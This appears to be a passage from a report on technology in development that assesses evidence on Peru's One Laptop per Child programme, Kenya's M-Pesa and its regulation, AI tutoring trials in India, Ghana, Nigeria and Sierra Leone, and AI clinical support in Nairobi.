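Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who studies technology in poor countries, has a general explanation for results like these. Toyama (2011) argues in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that technology mainly magnifies the institutional forces already at work. People differ in their access to a tool, their ability to use it and what they want from it, so a technology meant to close a gap can widen it. On this view, laptops help schools that already teach well but do little for the rest.

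The average result in Peru fits the idea that technology amplifies the teaching already in place. In the schools Cristia's team studied, only about 6 per cent of second-graders had met the national standard in mathematics or language before the programme, so there was little good teaching to amplify.

A stricter test of Toyama's argument is whether stronger schools and pupils gained more. In the first trial, neither stronger nor weaker schools improved in mathematics or language. The apparent gains in thinking skills were concentrated in the stronger schools, but that difference could be due to chance. In the 2024 version of the long-run study, delays in finishing primary school were larger among children of less educated parents, and children from poorer homes accounted for the extra use of laptops for entertainment. These patterns weakly support Toyama's argument. The Kenyan business adviser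 described in the World Bank's report is a clearer case, since strong owners gained from it and weak ones lost.

The theory is also hard to disprove, because one can always blame a failed project on missing capacity afterwards. It becomes useful when someone measures capacity beforehand and predicts where a technology will work. The theory may also understate what design can do. Software that teaches a specific subject has raised test scores in several trials in developing countries, mostly where it came with extra lesson time.

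### Uruguay and the case for the defence

The idea had a better chance of working in Uruguay. A state technology laboratory ran the country's programme, Plan Ceibal, and planned to connect every participating school to the internet and to reach every primary pupil in the country by 2009. It was the only such programme to cover a whole country.

An early study of 27 Uruguayan schools found gains in both mathematics and language. de Melo, Machado and Miranda (2014) later compared pupils who had received their laptops at different dates and found no effect on either subject in the first two years. They suggested this was because teachers did not have to take any training and pupils used the laptops in class mainly to look things up online. According to Cueto's team, *Technology and Educational Choices* (Yanguas, 2020) found no effect on whether the children later finished high school or went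 on to higher education, though some students seem to have moved from science and technology degrees to social science.

These results count against the idea that internet access and good organisation would have made the Peruvian programme succeed. They also fit poorly with Toyama's argument, unless the capacity that matters is teachers having a plan for using the laptops rather than the state being well run.

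Defenders also object that the programme was never meant to raise test scores. OLPC's stated mission was joyful, self-directed learning, which an exam could miss. But the evaluators wrote on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog that mathematics and language were the programme's declared objective. They also measured motivation, attendance and children's confidence in their schoolwork. None improved, and confidence fell slightly.

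Four years into the programme, pupils in Peru's laptop schools scored 0.4 SD higher on a test of using the OLPC laptop. This was a real benefit for children who had never owned a computer, but an employer in Lima would be unlikely to use OLPC's own software. The pupils' skill with ordinary computers rose by less than half as much, and their internet skills did not clearly improve.

The project's most lasting benefit may have been commercial. Kraemer and colleagues credit it with pushing computer makers to develop their own cheap, low-power laptops, including a 2007 Asus model that sold more than 300,000 units. But they doubt that companies can profitably serve the poorest children, whom Negroponte had set out to reach.

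### Counting machines

The attention that began in Tunis focused on the laptops themselves. When Peru's order came through, Negroponte told a reporter that it had been "notarized five minutes ago" and would help bring in other countries. OLPC's website gave one total per country, which combined laptops delivered, shipped and merely ordered. It listed 145,000 for Peru when Kraemer's team could confirm that 40,000 were in use. For Rwanda it listed 16,000, of which 10,000 had arrived and none had reached pupils.

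No one was required to publish a matching figure for learning. Pilot projects in half a dozen countries reported better attendance and discipline, but many of the evaluations were neither independent nor systematic. In MIT's 2017 interview *Putting Technology in Its Place*, Toyama complains that anecdotes keep this kind of project going. Arahuay's ten new pupils were one such anecdote, but the trial found no rise in enrolment.

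Peru had already received its 902,000 laptops when Cristia's team published their results in February 2012. But the country had been testing second-graders in mathematics and reading every year since 2007, so from the first year of the lottery the ministry could have compared scores in schools with and without laptops.

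## M-Pesa mobile money in Kenya

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, in March 2007. M-Pesa spread much faster than One Laptop per Child did, and there is better evidence that it helped people.

### How a transfer works

Suppose a cook in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 shillings to her mother in a distant village. She hands the cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper who also sells phone credit. The agent sends 1,000 shillings of electronic money from his M-Pesa account to hers, and she forwards it to her mother by text message. Her mother goes to an agent near the village, sends him the electronic money and gets cash in return.

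Early on, M-Pesa deposits were free, a transfer cost 30 shillings (about 40 US cents), and withdrawals cost 1 to 2 per cent (Jack and Suri 2014, *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*). The recipient needed a phone but not an M-Pesa account.

Agents buy their electronic money in advance by paying cash into a bank account held in trust. The system depends on one rule:

cash in the trust account = all electronic money held by customers and agents

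When the cook makes her deposit, she gives the agent 1,000 shillings in cash and the agent transfers 1,000 shillings of electronic money to her. The total stays the same, and nobody has lent any money. The practical weakness is that agents run out of money to exchange. In 2010, 31 per cent ran out of electronic money at least once a fortnight, and 16 per cent ran out of cash.

Kenyans were already sending money home before M-Pesa, at greater cost and risk. In 2006, 58 per cent of those who sent money within the country had a relative or friend carry it, and 27 per cent used a bus or minibus company, according to *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study that the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks, produced with the Central Bank of Kenya. Only 19 per cent of Kenyans had a bank account, but more than half owned a phone or could borrow one. The average transfer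 in Jack and Suri's survey travelled about 200 km, a bus ride that cost about five dollars. M-Pesa did not require new habits, whereas Peru's laptops required teachers to change their lessons. This fits Toyama's argument that technology amplifies what people already do.

### From small loans to sending money home

Britain's aid ministry awarded one million pounds to Vodafone, the British company that part-owns Safaricom, as Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere recount in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019). Vodafone first tested M-Pesa as a way for borrowers to receive and repay small loans by phone. The lenders' computer systems proved too hard to connect, and customers were more interested in sending money, so the team built the service around transfers.

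M-Pesa had 175,000 customers by June 2007 and 8.5 million by November 2009. By about 2015, 96 per cent of Kenyan households had at least one user, and the country had 110,000 agents, about 40 for every cash machine. Copies in other countries, "from Afghanistan to Romania", had mixed results, according to LSE (2020). In South Africa, two large operators closed their services because costs were high and many people already had bank accounts.

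### How households coped with bad months

Jack and Suri surveyed 2,282 households in 2008 and again in 2009–10, while the share using M-Pesa rose from 43 to 70 per cent. They asked about unexpected setbacks in the previous six months, such as illness or a failed harvest, and about spending. In simplified form, they estimated:

effect of a setback on consumption = γ + β × (1 if the household uses M-Pesa, 0 if not)

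Here γ is the effect of a setback on non-users' consumption, and β is the difference M-Pesa makes to that effect. Non-users' consumption fell by about 7 per cent after a setback, while the effect for users, γ + β, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Users were also about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from others after a setback, and they received it from more people, which suggests that M-Pesa helped through these transfers.

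M-Pesa users were richer and better educated on average, so they might have coped better with setbacks anyway. To account for this, Jack and Suri compared each household with itself over time and let the effect of a setback vary with education, occupation and use of banks. They also repeated the analysis using the number of nearby agents instead of M-Pesa use. Older survey data showed that households in areas that later gained many agents had coped no better before M-Pesa arrived.

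The economist Nazila Alinaghi rewrote the analysis from the original data and got nearly the same results (*Risk sharing and transaction costs*, 2019), though she could not reproduce a few tables because the data for them were unavailable. Her work makes a coding error unlikely, but it cannot rule out bias in the survey itself.

### Did M-Pesa lift 194,000 households out of poverty?

The best-known figure comes from a later study, *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016). It estimated that M-Pesa had lifted at least 194,000 households out of extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than $1.25 a day, and had led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main work.

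Because M-Pesa was not randomly assigned, Suri and Jack measured the increase in agents within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010. They then compared living standards in 2014 among households in the same "location", an administrative unit of about 3,000 households. The estimate measures the effect of having more agents nearby, whether or not a household used them.

This comparison shows cause and effect only if agents opened without regard to which households were about to prosper, and nothing else that raises incomes arrived with them. Suri and Jack argue that the early expansion was close to haphazard. Gubbins, in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* (2017), explains that Safaricom received too many agent applications to consider local conditions. He also points out an exception in the study's own checks: agent numbers grew faster where more people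 already had bank accounts.

For each additional mobile money agent, consumption per person in 2014 was about 1.2 per cent higher overall and 3.1 per cent higher in households headed by women. In those households, the arrival of six new agents, compared with none, was associated with 18.5 per cent higher consumption and an extreme poverty rate 9.2 percentage points lower.

Suri and Jack also estimated the effect on consumption growth between 2008 and 2014. The overall estimate was −0.3 per cent per agent, statistically no different from zero. Since each extra agent was associated with 1.2 per cent higher consumption in 2014 but no faster growth since 2008, most of the gap must have existed in 2008. Subtracting the growth estimate from the 2014 estimate gives a 2008 gap of about 1.5 per cent. M-Pesa was more than a year old by then, so the gap could be an early benefit, or agents could have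 opened near people who were already better off. The 194,000 figure depends on poverty levels in 2014, so it has the same weakness.

The result for households headed by women is better supported, because their consumption also grew faster, by 1.4 per cent per agent. Gubbins suggests that relatives in better-off households may have been sending them more money. That would still reduce poverty, but part of the gain would be a transfer within families rather than new income.

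The national total is also a large extrapolation. Suri and Jack multiplied the effect per agent by the average increase in agents and by the number of households in Kenya. Their sample left out Nairobi and the far north and was much more urban than the country as a whole. By 2014 it had also lost 35 per cent of its households outside Nairobi, although adjusting for these losses changed the poverty results little. They describe 194,000 as 2 per cent of Kenyan households, but it would be nearly 4 per cent of the 5 million households they report elsewhere.

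### Objections from Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere

Bateman and his co-authors reject the 2016 study almost entirely. They argue that it has no control group, which goes too far, since households that gained few or no agents served as the comparison. They also argue that agents probably chose wealthier areas, which is a serious concern given the gap that already existed in 2008.

They also object that Suri and Jack ignored business failures, although about 46 per cent of small Kenyan firms close within a year. But the study measured household consumption in 2014, so its average already includes the losses of surveyed women whose shops had failed by then.

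The objection about displacement is harder to answer. A woman who opens a stall may take customers from a neighbour. If that neighbour is in the comparison group, the neighbour's loss makes M-Pesa's benefit look larger than it is. Debt could also distort the result, because a household that borrows to buy food records higher consumption until it has to repay.

Four years before the *Science* article, Jack, Suri and colleagues (2012) had told other critics that the data did not support claims that M-Pesa was leaving the poor behind or hurting them. Later research supports the protective effect more than the poverty claim. *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households*, a World Bank paper on Uganda, cites four studies in which mobile money helped households through setbacks, but only two in which it reduced poverty in the long run, one of them by Suri and Jack. The Gates Foundation's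 *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poverty* (2021) reports that mobile money in Bangladesh raised the value of transfers by 28 per cent and migration by 35 per cent. The foundation promotes mobile money and helped pay for the 2016 *Science* study.

### Debt, fraud and a dominant company

M-Pesa later became a channel for borrowing. M-Shwari lets customers open a bank account and take out instant loans through M-Pesa. It had more than 15 million accounts by 2019, in a country of about 50 million people. Bateman and colleagues link such loans to rising debt and to online gambling, especially among young people with low incomes. They don't estimate how much of the debt M-Pesa caused, but it clearly made borrowing and betting easier.

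Fraud is harder to assess. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion reports that in a September 2008 survey of more than 3,000 users, more than 80 per cent were happy with the service and a few complained of attempted fraud. Most of M-Pesa's growth came later, so the survey is a poor guide to fraud at today's scale.

By June 2020, M-Pesa had 30.2 million of Kenya's 30.5 million active mobile money subscriptions, about 99 per cent. Its operator, Safaricom, made a profit of roughly 620 million dollars in the year to March 2019, and M-Pesa brought in 31 per cent of its revenue. Bateman's team call this "digital mining" of the poor for foreign shareholders, though the Kenyan government owns 35 per cent of the company. M-Pesa saved customers money at first. In 2008 they paid about 51 shillings on average to send money with it, against 145 by bus courier and 184 through the postal bank. But with so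 few competitors, Safaricom has little reason to keep cutting its prices.

### What the central bank required

Safaricom approached the Central Bank of Kenya in August 2006. Officials wanted to know whether M-Pesa was a bank, whether criminals could launder money through it and whether the technology was reliable. The central bank's lawyers concluded in January 2007 that M-Pesa was not a bank, because Safaricom would not lend out customers' money or pay interest on it.

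No Kenyan law covered payment services run by companies other than banks, so in February 2007 the central bank sent Safaricom a short letter of no objection that allowed it to launch M-Pesa on certain conditions. Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud, loss of money and loss of privacy, guard against money laundering, and keep records for the authorities. It also had to report to the central bank every month.

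The trust account was the main protection for customers. Njuguna Ndung'u, who became governor of the central bank in March 2007, writes in *A Digital Financial Services Revolution in Kenya* that Safaricom could not use the money in the account and could not create electronic money without receiving the same amount in cash. Jack and Suri wrote that Safaricom had unrestricted access to the account, which conflicts with Ndung'u's description of the trust deed. Customers' money was also only as safe as the commercial bank holding it.

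The central bank capped transfers at 35,000 shillings (about 470 dollars) and balances at 50,000. The caps limited how much a customer could lose and made the service less useful to criminals. They probably inconvenienced few people, since the average transfer was about 25 dollars.

The technical checks were less independent, because Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that developed M-Pesa's software, also audited its security. A company has an interest in passing its own work, though the tests may still have been thorough.

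Fuller rules came later, starting with draft guidelines that the central bank commissioned in 2009 and used before parliament passed a payments law. Banks gained the right to use agents in 2010, and Safaricom's agents could work for its competitors from 2014. Yet M-Pesa's market share in 2020 suggests that opening the agent network did little to reduce Safaricom's dominance.

### Did oversight slow M-Pesa or help it?

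The review took about six months, a short delay for a service that then gained millions of customers within two years. Permission to start before parliament had written a law probably saved much more time than the review took.

It is less certain that the safeguards made people trust M-Pesa. Customers may instead have trusted Safaricom's brand, or the text message confirming that their money had arrived. CGAP's *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?* reports that William Jack stressed how powerful that message was. A rival service, Sokotele, also launched in 2007 and failed, so permission to operate was not enough to attract users. VoxEU reports evidence that "enabling" regulation helps mobile money services survive, but such regulation both lets companies in and protects customers, and the two effects are hard to separate.

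The safeguards helped in December 2008, when banks were complaining about unfair competition and the finance minister, John Michuki, ordered an audit. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he said. The central bank already had the legal opinion, the monthly reports and the user survey, and in January 2009 it explained publicly how the trust protected customers. Without those records, it would have had much less evidence to reassure the minister or customers thinking of withdrawing their money. This supports the idea that near-term safety and development can reinforce each other, although most of the evidence comes from the central bank and its former governor, who were defending their own decisions.

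### What carries over to AI

M-Pesa was easier to supervise than most AI services because it did one narrow job. In a debate with Zimmerman and Meinrath, Ignacio Mas described mobile money as banking reduced to "its bare essentials". A regulator could list the main ways a transfer might go wrong, but not everything a pupil might ask an AI tutor.

M-Pesa customers could spot mistakes. If a customer sent 1,000 shillings and her mother received 100, both would know within minutes. A patient who gets plausible but wrong advice from a chatbot may never find out, so high user satisfaction is much weaker evidence of safety for a medical chatbot than it was for M-Pesa.

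The central bank could also check the whole system by comparing the trust account's balance with the total amount of electronic money. An education or health ministry that buys access to a foreign AI model has no such figure to check, and it may not know when the supplier changes the model. This is one reason small states have begun to demand more control over the models they buy.

The central bank's gradual approval of M-Pesa is easier to copy. Safaricom asked the bank for approval before adding each new use, such as school fees and salaries, and the bank raised the caps as it gained confidence. A health ministry could limit a chatbot to a few common illnesses, require records of its answers, and widen its use only after someone other than the developer had tested it. The ministry would need staff able to judge those records and would have to watch for new functions, since rules designed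 for transfers did little to protect M-Pesa's customers from debt once it began offering loans.

Such limits help with near-term safety but not frontier safety, because they work only within a country's own systems, as Kenya's caps did.

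## AI tutors in Ghana and Nigeria

Peru gave pupils laptops with almost no teaching support, and those pupils learned no more mathematics or reading than pupils without them. Software that does some of the teaching has produced better results, and the best-studied example from a poorer country predates today's chatbots.

### Mindspark in Delhi and Rajasthan

Mindspark, made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives, tests what a pupil can do and sets exercises at that level from a bank of more than 45,000 questions. Indian teachers mostly follow the textbook for the grade, which is far too hard for many pupils. In the first major trial, in Delhi, the average sixth-grader was about two and a half grades behind in maths and the average ninth-grader about four and a half.

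That trial, reported in *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019), recruited 619 pupils and offered about half of them, by lottery, free places at after-school centres. Each 90-minute session combined 45 minutes on the software with 45 minutes of teaching in a group of about 15. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.23 higher in Hindi than the other pupils, although only 58 per cent of winners had taken up their places. According to a summary, also titled *Disrupting Education?*, by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the programme cost about 15 dollars per pupil a month, compared with 22 dollars in the pupils' public schools.

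These pupils were volunteers who got extra hours in well-run centres. In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) tested a version that ordinary government schools in Rajasthan could run. They randomly chose 40 of 80 schools to replace between a quarter and a half of their maths and Hindi lessons with Mindspark. This was risky because earlier attempts to replace lessons with computer time had lowered scores in India and made no difference in Brazil. After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were 0.22 SD ahead in maths and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi, at a cost of 25 to 41 dollars per pupil a year, including computers.

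Mindspark pupils' marks in school exams did not improve. More than 97 per cent of the maths questions that Mindspark gave eighth-graders were below eighth-grade level, so pupils were catching up on material that the exams no longer covered. The programme also depended on staff. When funders cut the number of computer-lab assistants in the third year, use of the software fell by about half before it recovered. By 2024–25 Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools with more than 266,000 pupils.

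### Rori in Ghana

Rising Academies, a school network, built Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. Rori is more scripted than the label "AI tutor" suggests. Pupils work through a fixed curriculum of more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions, and those who get stuck get a hint, then a worked solution. Language models interpret what pupils type and let them chat more freely about their goals and study habits. Rori works on cheap phones with a slow data connection, but WhatsApp needs internet access, so Rori is not the plain text-message service that Indermit Gill describes in the World Bank's foreword.

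Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori in 11 of the network's schools. They randomly assigned five to use it, and the other six carried on as usual. Pupils in the Rori schools got a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. Everyone took the same 35-question maths test in early February and late August 2023. Pupils with Rori improved by 5.13 questions and those in the comparison schools by 2.12. The difference was 3.01 questions, or 0.36 standard deviations (one standard deviation was about 8.3 questions).

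Henkel's team randomly assigned schools but calculated statistical significance as if they had randomly assigned the 477 pupils who took both tests. One good new maths teacher could raise the scores of nearly 50 pupils at once, so the trial provides much less independent information than 477 individually assigned pupils would. Five schools can be chosen from eleven in 462 ways, so even if the five Rori schools had made the five largest gains, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 0.002. Henkel and colleagues report a probability below 0.001, which random assignment of eleven schools cannot support.

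Absences from the second test also make the result less certain. Of the 637 pupils who took the first test, 30 per cent of those in the Rori schools missed the second, compared with 20 per cent in the other schools. Those who missed it had started with lower scores. Henkel's team reply that they measured each pupil's improvement. But pupils who are often absent may be those who would have improved least, and the Rori group lost more of them.

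The effect could still be real, and the marginal cost is low. Henkel and colleagues estimate it at about 5 dollars per pupil, which they expect schools could reach after paying for the initial setup.

### How 0.36 SD becomes a year of learning

Henkel and colleagues describe the gain as roughly an extra year of learning. Claims of this kind come from a simple division:

years of learning = effect ÷ normal gain in one school year

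The effect comes from the trial, but someone has to choose the normal gain. *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links the "years" in the African trials to a World Bank estimate that pupils in low- and middle-income countries gain 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy per school year. Other sources for the normal gain give quite different answers for Rori:

| Source of the normal gain | SD per year | Rori's 0.36 SD in years |
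|---|---|---|
| World Bank literacy estimate, low end | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| World Bank literacy estimate, high end | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| Rori's own comparison schools, February to August | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Comparison schools in Rajasthan, maths | 0.31 | 1.2 |

The same tutor's effect can therefore equal anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 years of learning. The conversion also makes programmes in bad schools look more effective. If pupils somewhere normally gained only 0.06 SD a year, Rori's effect would count as six years of learning, although they would have gained no more maths from Rori than the pupils in Ghana did.

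Test-score gains fade, although the phrase "year of learning" makes them sound permanent. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that 60 to 70 per cent of a gain survives into the following year. At that rate, the 0.36 SD gain would shrink to between 0.22 and 0.25 SD. A minister could express the result plainly by saying that Rori pupils answered three more of the 35 questions correctly.

### The chatbot programme in Edo State

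The trial in Nigeria used a general-purpose chatbot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English programme run in nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. The researchers invited first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, and drew lots among the 52 per cent who were interested. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, and average attendance was 72 per cent, or about 13 hours of tutoring.

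Pupils worked in pairs on Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each session covered a topic from the national curriculum and opened with a prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor and help pupils reason instead of just giving answers. Teachers, who had three days of training, walked around the room, kept pupils on task and warned them that the chatbot could make things up.

The widely quoted effect of 0.31 SD comes from a test that mixed English with questions about AI and digital skills. When these subjects are scored separately, pupils gained 0.24 SD in English, 0.31 SD in knowledge of AI and 0.14 SD in digital skills, though the digital skills gain could plausibly be chance. Pupils who had spent six weeks with a chatbot would probably know more about AI, so the English result is the better guide. The most persuasive result is a gain of 0.21 SD in the end-of-year English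 exam, which the schools set independently and which covered much more than the programme had taught.

Only 64 per cent of lottery winners and 50 per cent of losers took the final test. De Simone's team recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils, and it stayed positive. Excluding one large school, Idia College, reduced the overall effect from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis for the World Bank and reproduced every result in the paper, which makes errors in the code unlikely, but nobody has yet repeated the programme with new pupils.

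De Simone and colleagues convert the gains into 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, assuming that Nigerian pupils normally gain about 0.16 standard deviations a year. If pupils instead normally learned at the pace measured for maths in Rajasthan's comparison schools, the gain in English would equal about nine months of schooling. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported years of progress "in just weeks".

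The forecast for a longer programme is harder to believe. De Simone's team found that each extra session was associated with a gain of about 0.031 SD. Multiplying that by the 72 sessions in a full school year gives 2.2 SD, enough to lift an average pupil above nearly 99 per cent of classmates. They saw no diminishing returns within six weeks, but Muralidharan and Singh did over a longer period with the Mindspark software. Its effect in maths was 0.22 SD after 18 months and only 0.24 SD after 30, partly because earlier gains had faded and partly because pupils used the software less in the third year.

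The pilot cost 48 dollars per pupil, and De Simone's team estimates that a full year would cost 124 dollars per pupil. The team chose schools that already had computer labs, so a school that had to build one would pay more.

### Was it the chatbot or the extra hours?

Pupils in Edo who lost the lottery got no extra sessions, so the trial measures the combined effect of the chatbot, teacher, lesson plan and about 13 more hours of English. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time alone explains the result, because extra teaching usually has little effect in groups as large as theirs, which averaged 30 pupils. Their argument is reasonable but relies on other studies. They recommend a further trial in which one group gets tutoring from teachers without the technology.

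Rori's gains may also partly reflect extra study time, since its users got up to an hour more maths practice a week. In Rajasthan, Muralidharan and Singh partly addressed this problem by looking at classes in which Mindspark and lessons together took no more time than lessons alone did in the matching comparison school. The gains in these classes were nearly the same as overall. Well-designed software can evidently teach more per hour than these schools did, at least when it adapts to pupils who are years behind.

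The best evidence on a modern chatbot comes from Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Teachers in the classes drawn by lot used Google's Gemini in half of their normal maths lessons for eight weeks. All the teachers received the same training before the draw. An outside firm set and marked the tests.

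Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher. With only 48 classes, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. A few classes logged more time with Gemini than the 24 hours timetabled for maths over eight weeks, so some may have added lessons. The Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, pair work and a structured lesson plan, any of which might have helped. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress, which comes from dividing 0.258 SD by the World Bank's figures of 0.21 and 0.15 SD per year.

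Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit was about 0.2 SD smaller for each SD lower a pupil's starting score was, so a pupil one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. In Edo, stronger pupils and those from better-off homes also gained more. For some of the poorer pupils there, the programme was one of their first experiences with a computer. The larger gains for stronger pupils fit Kentaro Toyama's view that technology amplifies existing differences. However, Mindspark, which starts from a diagnostic test, helped weak and strong pupils about equally in both of its trials, which suggests that software designers can reduce this effect. The Google team plan to work on the problem and expect the main barriers to be reading ability, motivation and digital skills.

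### When a chatbot makes pupils worse

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared maths practice with and without AI among nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give away answers. A second group had a version with guardrails, which gave hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

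In practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the guarded version scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, however, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than those without AI, as many had relied on the chatbot instead of learning to solve the problems themselves. The guardrails largely removed this harm, but the guarded group's gains in practice did not lead to comparable gains in the exam. A ministry that judged the plain chatbot by practice scores alone would have wrongly concluded that it helped pupils learn.

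The experiment ran for only four sessions, and plain chatbots do not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let a random half use AI. That half scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, both times without AI. The gains lasted for students who asked the chatbot to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them, but this comparison is weak because students chose how to use the chatbot and probably fewer than ten used it only to write for them.

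The students in that study were older and knew they would be tested on what they had learned. A 15-year-old with a page of equations has more to gain from copying the answer. In Sierra Leone, Google locked pupils' accounts into a tutoring mode called Guided Learning, and another Gemini model counted only about 2 per cent of Gemini's messages as giving direct solutions.

Human supervision is a stronger safeguard, though it costs more. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi (2025), describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, in which expert tutors checked every message from the AI before pupils saw it. The tutors approved 76 per cent with almost no changes, and pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor. The remaining quarter needed more editing or replacement, and a school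 with no expert tutors would have sent them unchanged.

In this case, near-term safety and development support each other. The same guardrail that protects pupils also helps them learn, so an education minister has a reason to insist on it even without any interest in AI safety for its own sake.

Guardrails at school don't apply to the chatbots pupils use at home. EdTech Hub's *Learners in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of low- and middle-income countries, concludes that children use generative AI outside school more than current data suggest, and with little oversight. Pupils who can get a free chatbot to do their homework may lose some of what they gain in supervised sessions.

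### What a minister could safely promise

The safest promise covers only supervised practice in schools with working devices, electricity and an internet connection. Based on the Rajasthan trial, the only large one here to last more than a year, a minister might expect a gain of about 0.2 SD after 18 months. That would be a good result, as the median effect in education trials in poorer countries is 0.10 SD. But the Rajasthan trial tested Mindspark, which is not a chatbot, so forecasts for programmes built on Gemini or Copilot should be more cautious until someone has followed pupils for a full year.

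A minister would be unwise to promise better exam results, since Mindspark raised learning without raising exam marks. The results in Edo and Sierra Leone also make it unwise to promise that weaker pupils will catch up. The 5-dollar price for Rori is a poor basis for a national budget because it excludes setup costs, on the assumption that schools have already paid them.

To limit costs, the World Bank advises ministries to begin with teachers and a few targeted uses before any systemwide rollout, according to a Bank text republished by eTrade for all. A gradual rollout also lets ministries choose the first schools by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. Muralidharan and Singh suggest a cheap way to spot problems early, which is to measure the hours pupils spend on the software. In Rajasthan, those hours closely tracked learning.

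Ministries would also need commitments from their suppliers. Six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro, as it did for its other users. The newer model may well have taught better, but a ministry that had tested the old model would have had no results for its replacement. A government negotiating for access to AI could reasonably ask for notice of such changes, a tutoring mode that pupils cannot switch off, and the usage records it needs to check whether the tutor works.

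## AI in frontline clinics

Health ministries face a harder version of the education ministries' problem, because a patient who goes home with the wrong diagnosis may not come back in time, whereas a pupil who gets a poor explanation can ask a teacher the next day. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of the deaths that health care could prevent in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. Better advice for the staff who saw them might therefore save many lives.

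### From 9,762 studies to 17

Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert looked for evidence that AI helps such staff in *Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Support Frontline Healthcare Workers in Low-Resource Settings* (2026), a background paper for the World Bank's report. With help from GPT-5, they screened more than 280,000 papers and found 9,762 studies of digital health tools that use AI. They then applied four filters:

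| Filter | Studies left |
|---|---|
| The tool supports frontline staff while they deal with patients | 22% (about 2,150) |
| Researchers tested it with those staff and real patients' data | under 4% (fewer than 390) |
| The test took place in a low-resource setting | 57 |
| The study measured the tool's effect on health, or on the quantity, quality or cost of care | 17 |

The first filter keeps tools for triage, prevention, screening and primary care, the services that most patients in poor countries use. The second removes studies that relied on written cases, on which language models already rivalled general physicians by 2024. The third matters because a tool that works in a well-equipped hospital may fail in a clinic with poor lighting or no laboratory. The last is whether the tool changed anything compared with care without it.

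The final share is 17 of 9,762 studies, or about 0.17 per cent, which the World Bank rounds to 0.2. The overall share makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it is, because most of the studies were not about frontline care. Among those that were, the share is about 0.8 per cent, which is still very low.

The World Bank gives no combined result for the 17 studies. The trials it describes elsewhere suggest that AI helps more reliably with narrow tasks than with whole consultations. In Kenyan drug shops, for example, software that reads malaria tests from photographs let a subsidy programme reward correct treatment. More customers took a test before treatment, and the cost per malaria patient treated fell. Broader tools have had weaker results. J-PAL describes a randomised trial of PROMPTS, a text-message helpdesk for pregnant women in Kenya that uses AI to answer questions and passes urgent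 cases to health professionals. Women with access reported modest improvements in knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best-studied general tool is AI Consult, which Penda Health, a Nairobi social enterprise, built for its own clinics. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. As the officer types notes, AI Consult sends them, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks the diagnosis and treatment. A red alert warns of a possibly serious mistake, but the officer still decides what to do.

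*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Clinicians with the AI tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda developed the tool, OpenAI supplied its model, and the two ran the study together, so both had an interest in the result.

The way the researchers counted errors is a bigger concern. Reviewers judged each visit afterwards from the written record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a review cannot account for anything the clinician missed or left out. If an officer never asks about a cough, neither the AI nor the reviewer will have that information.

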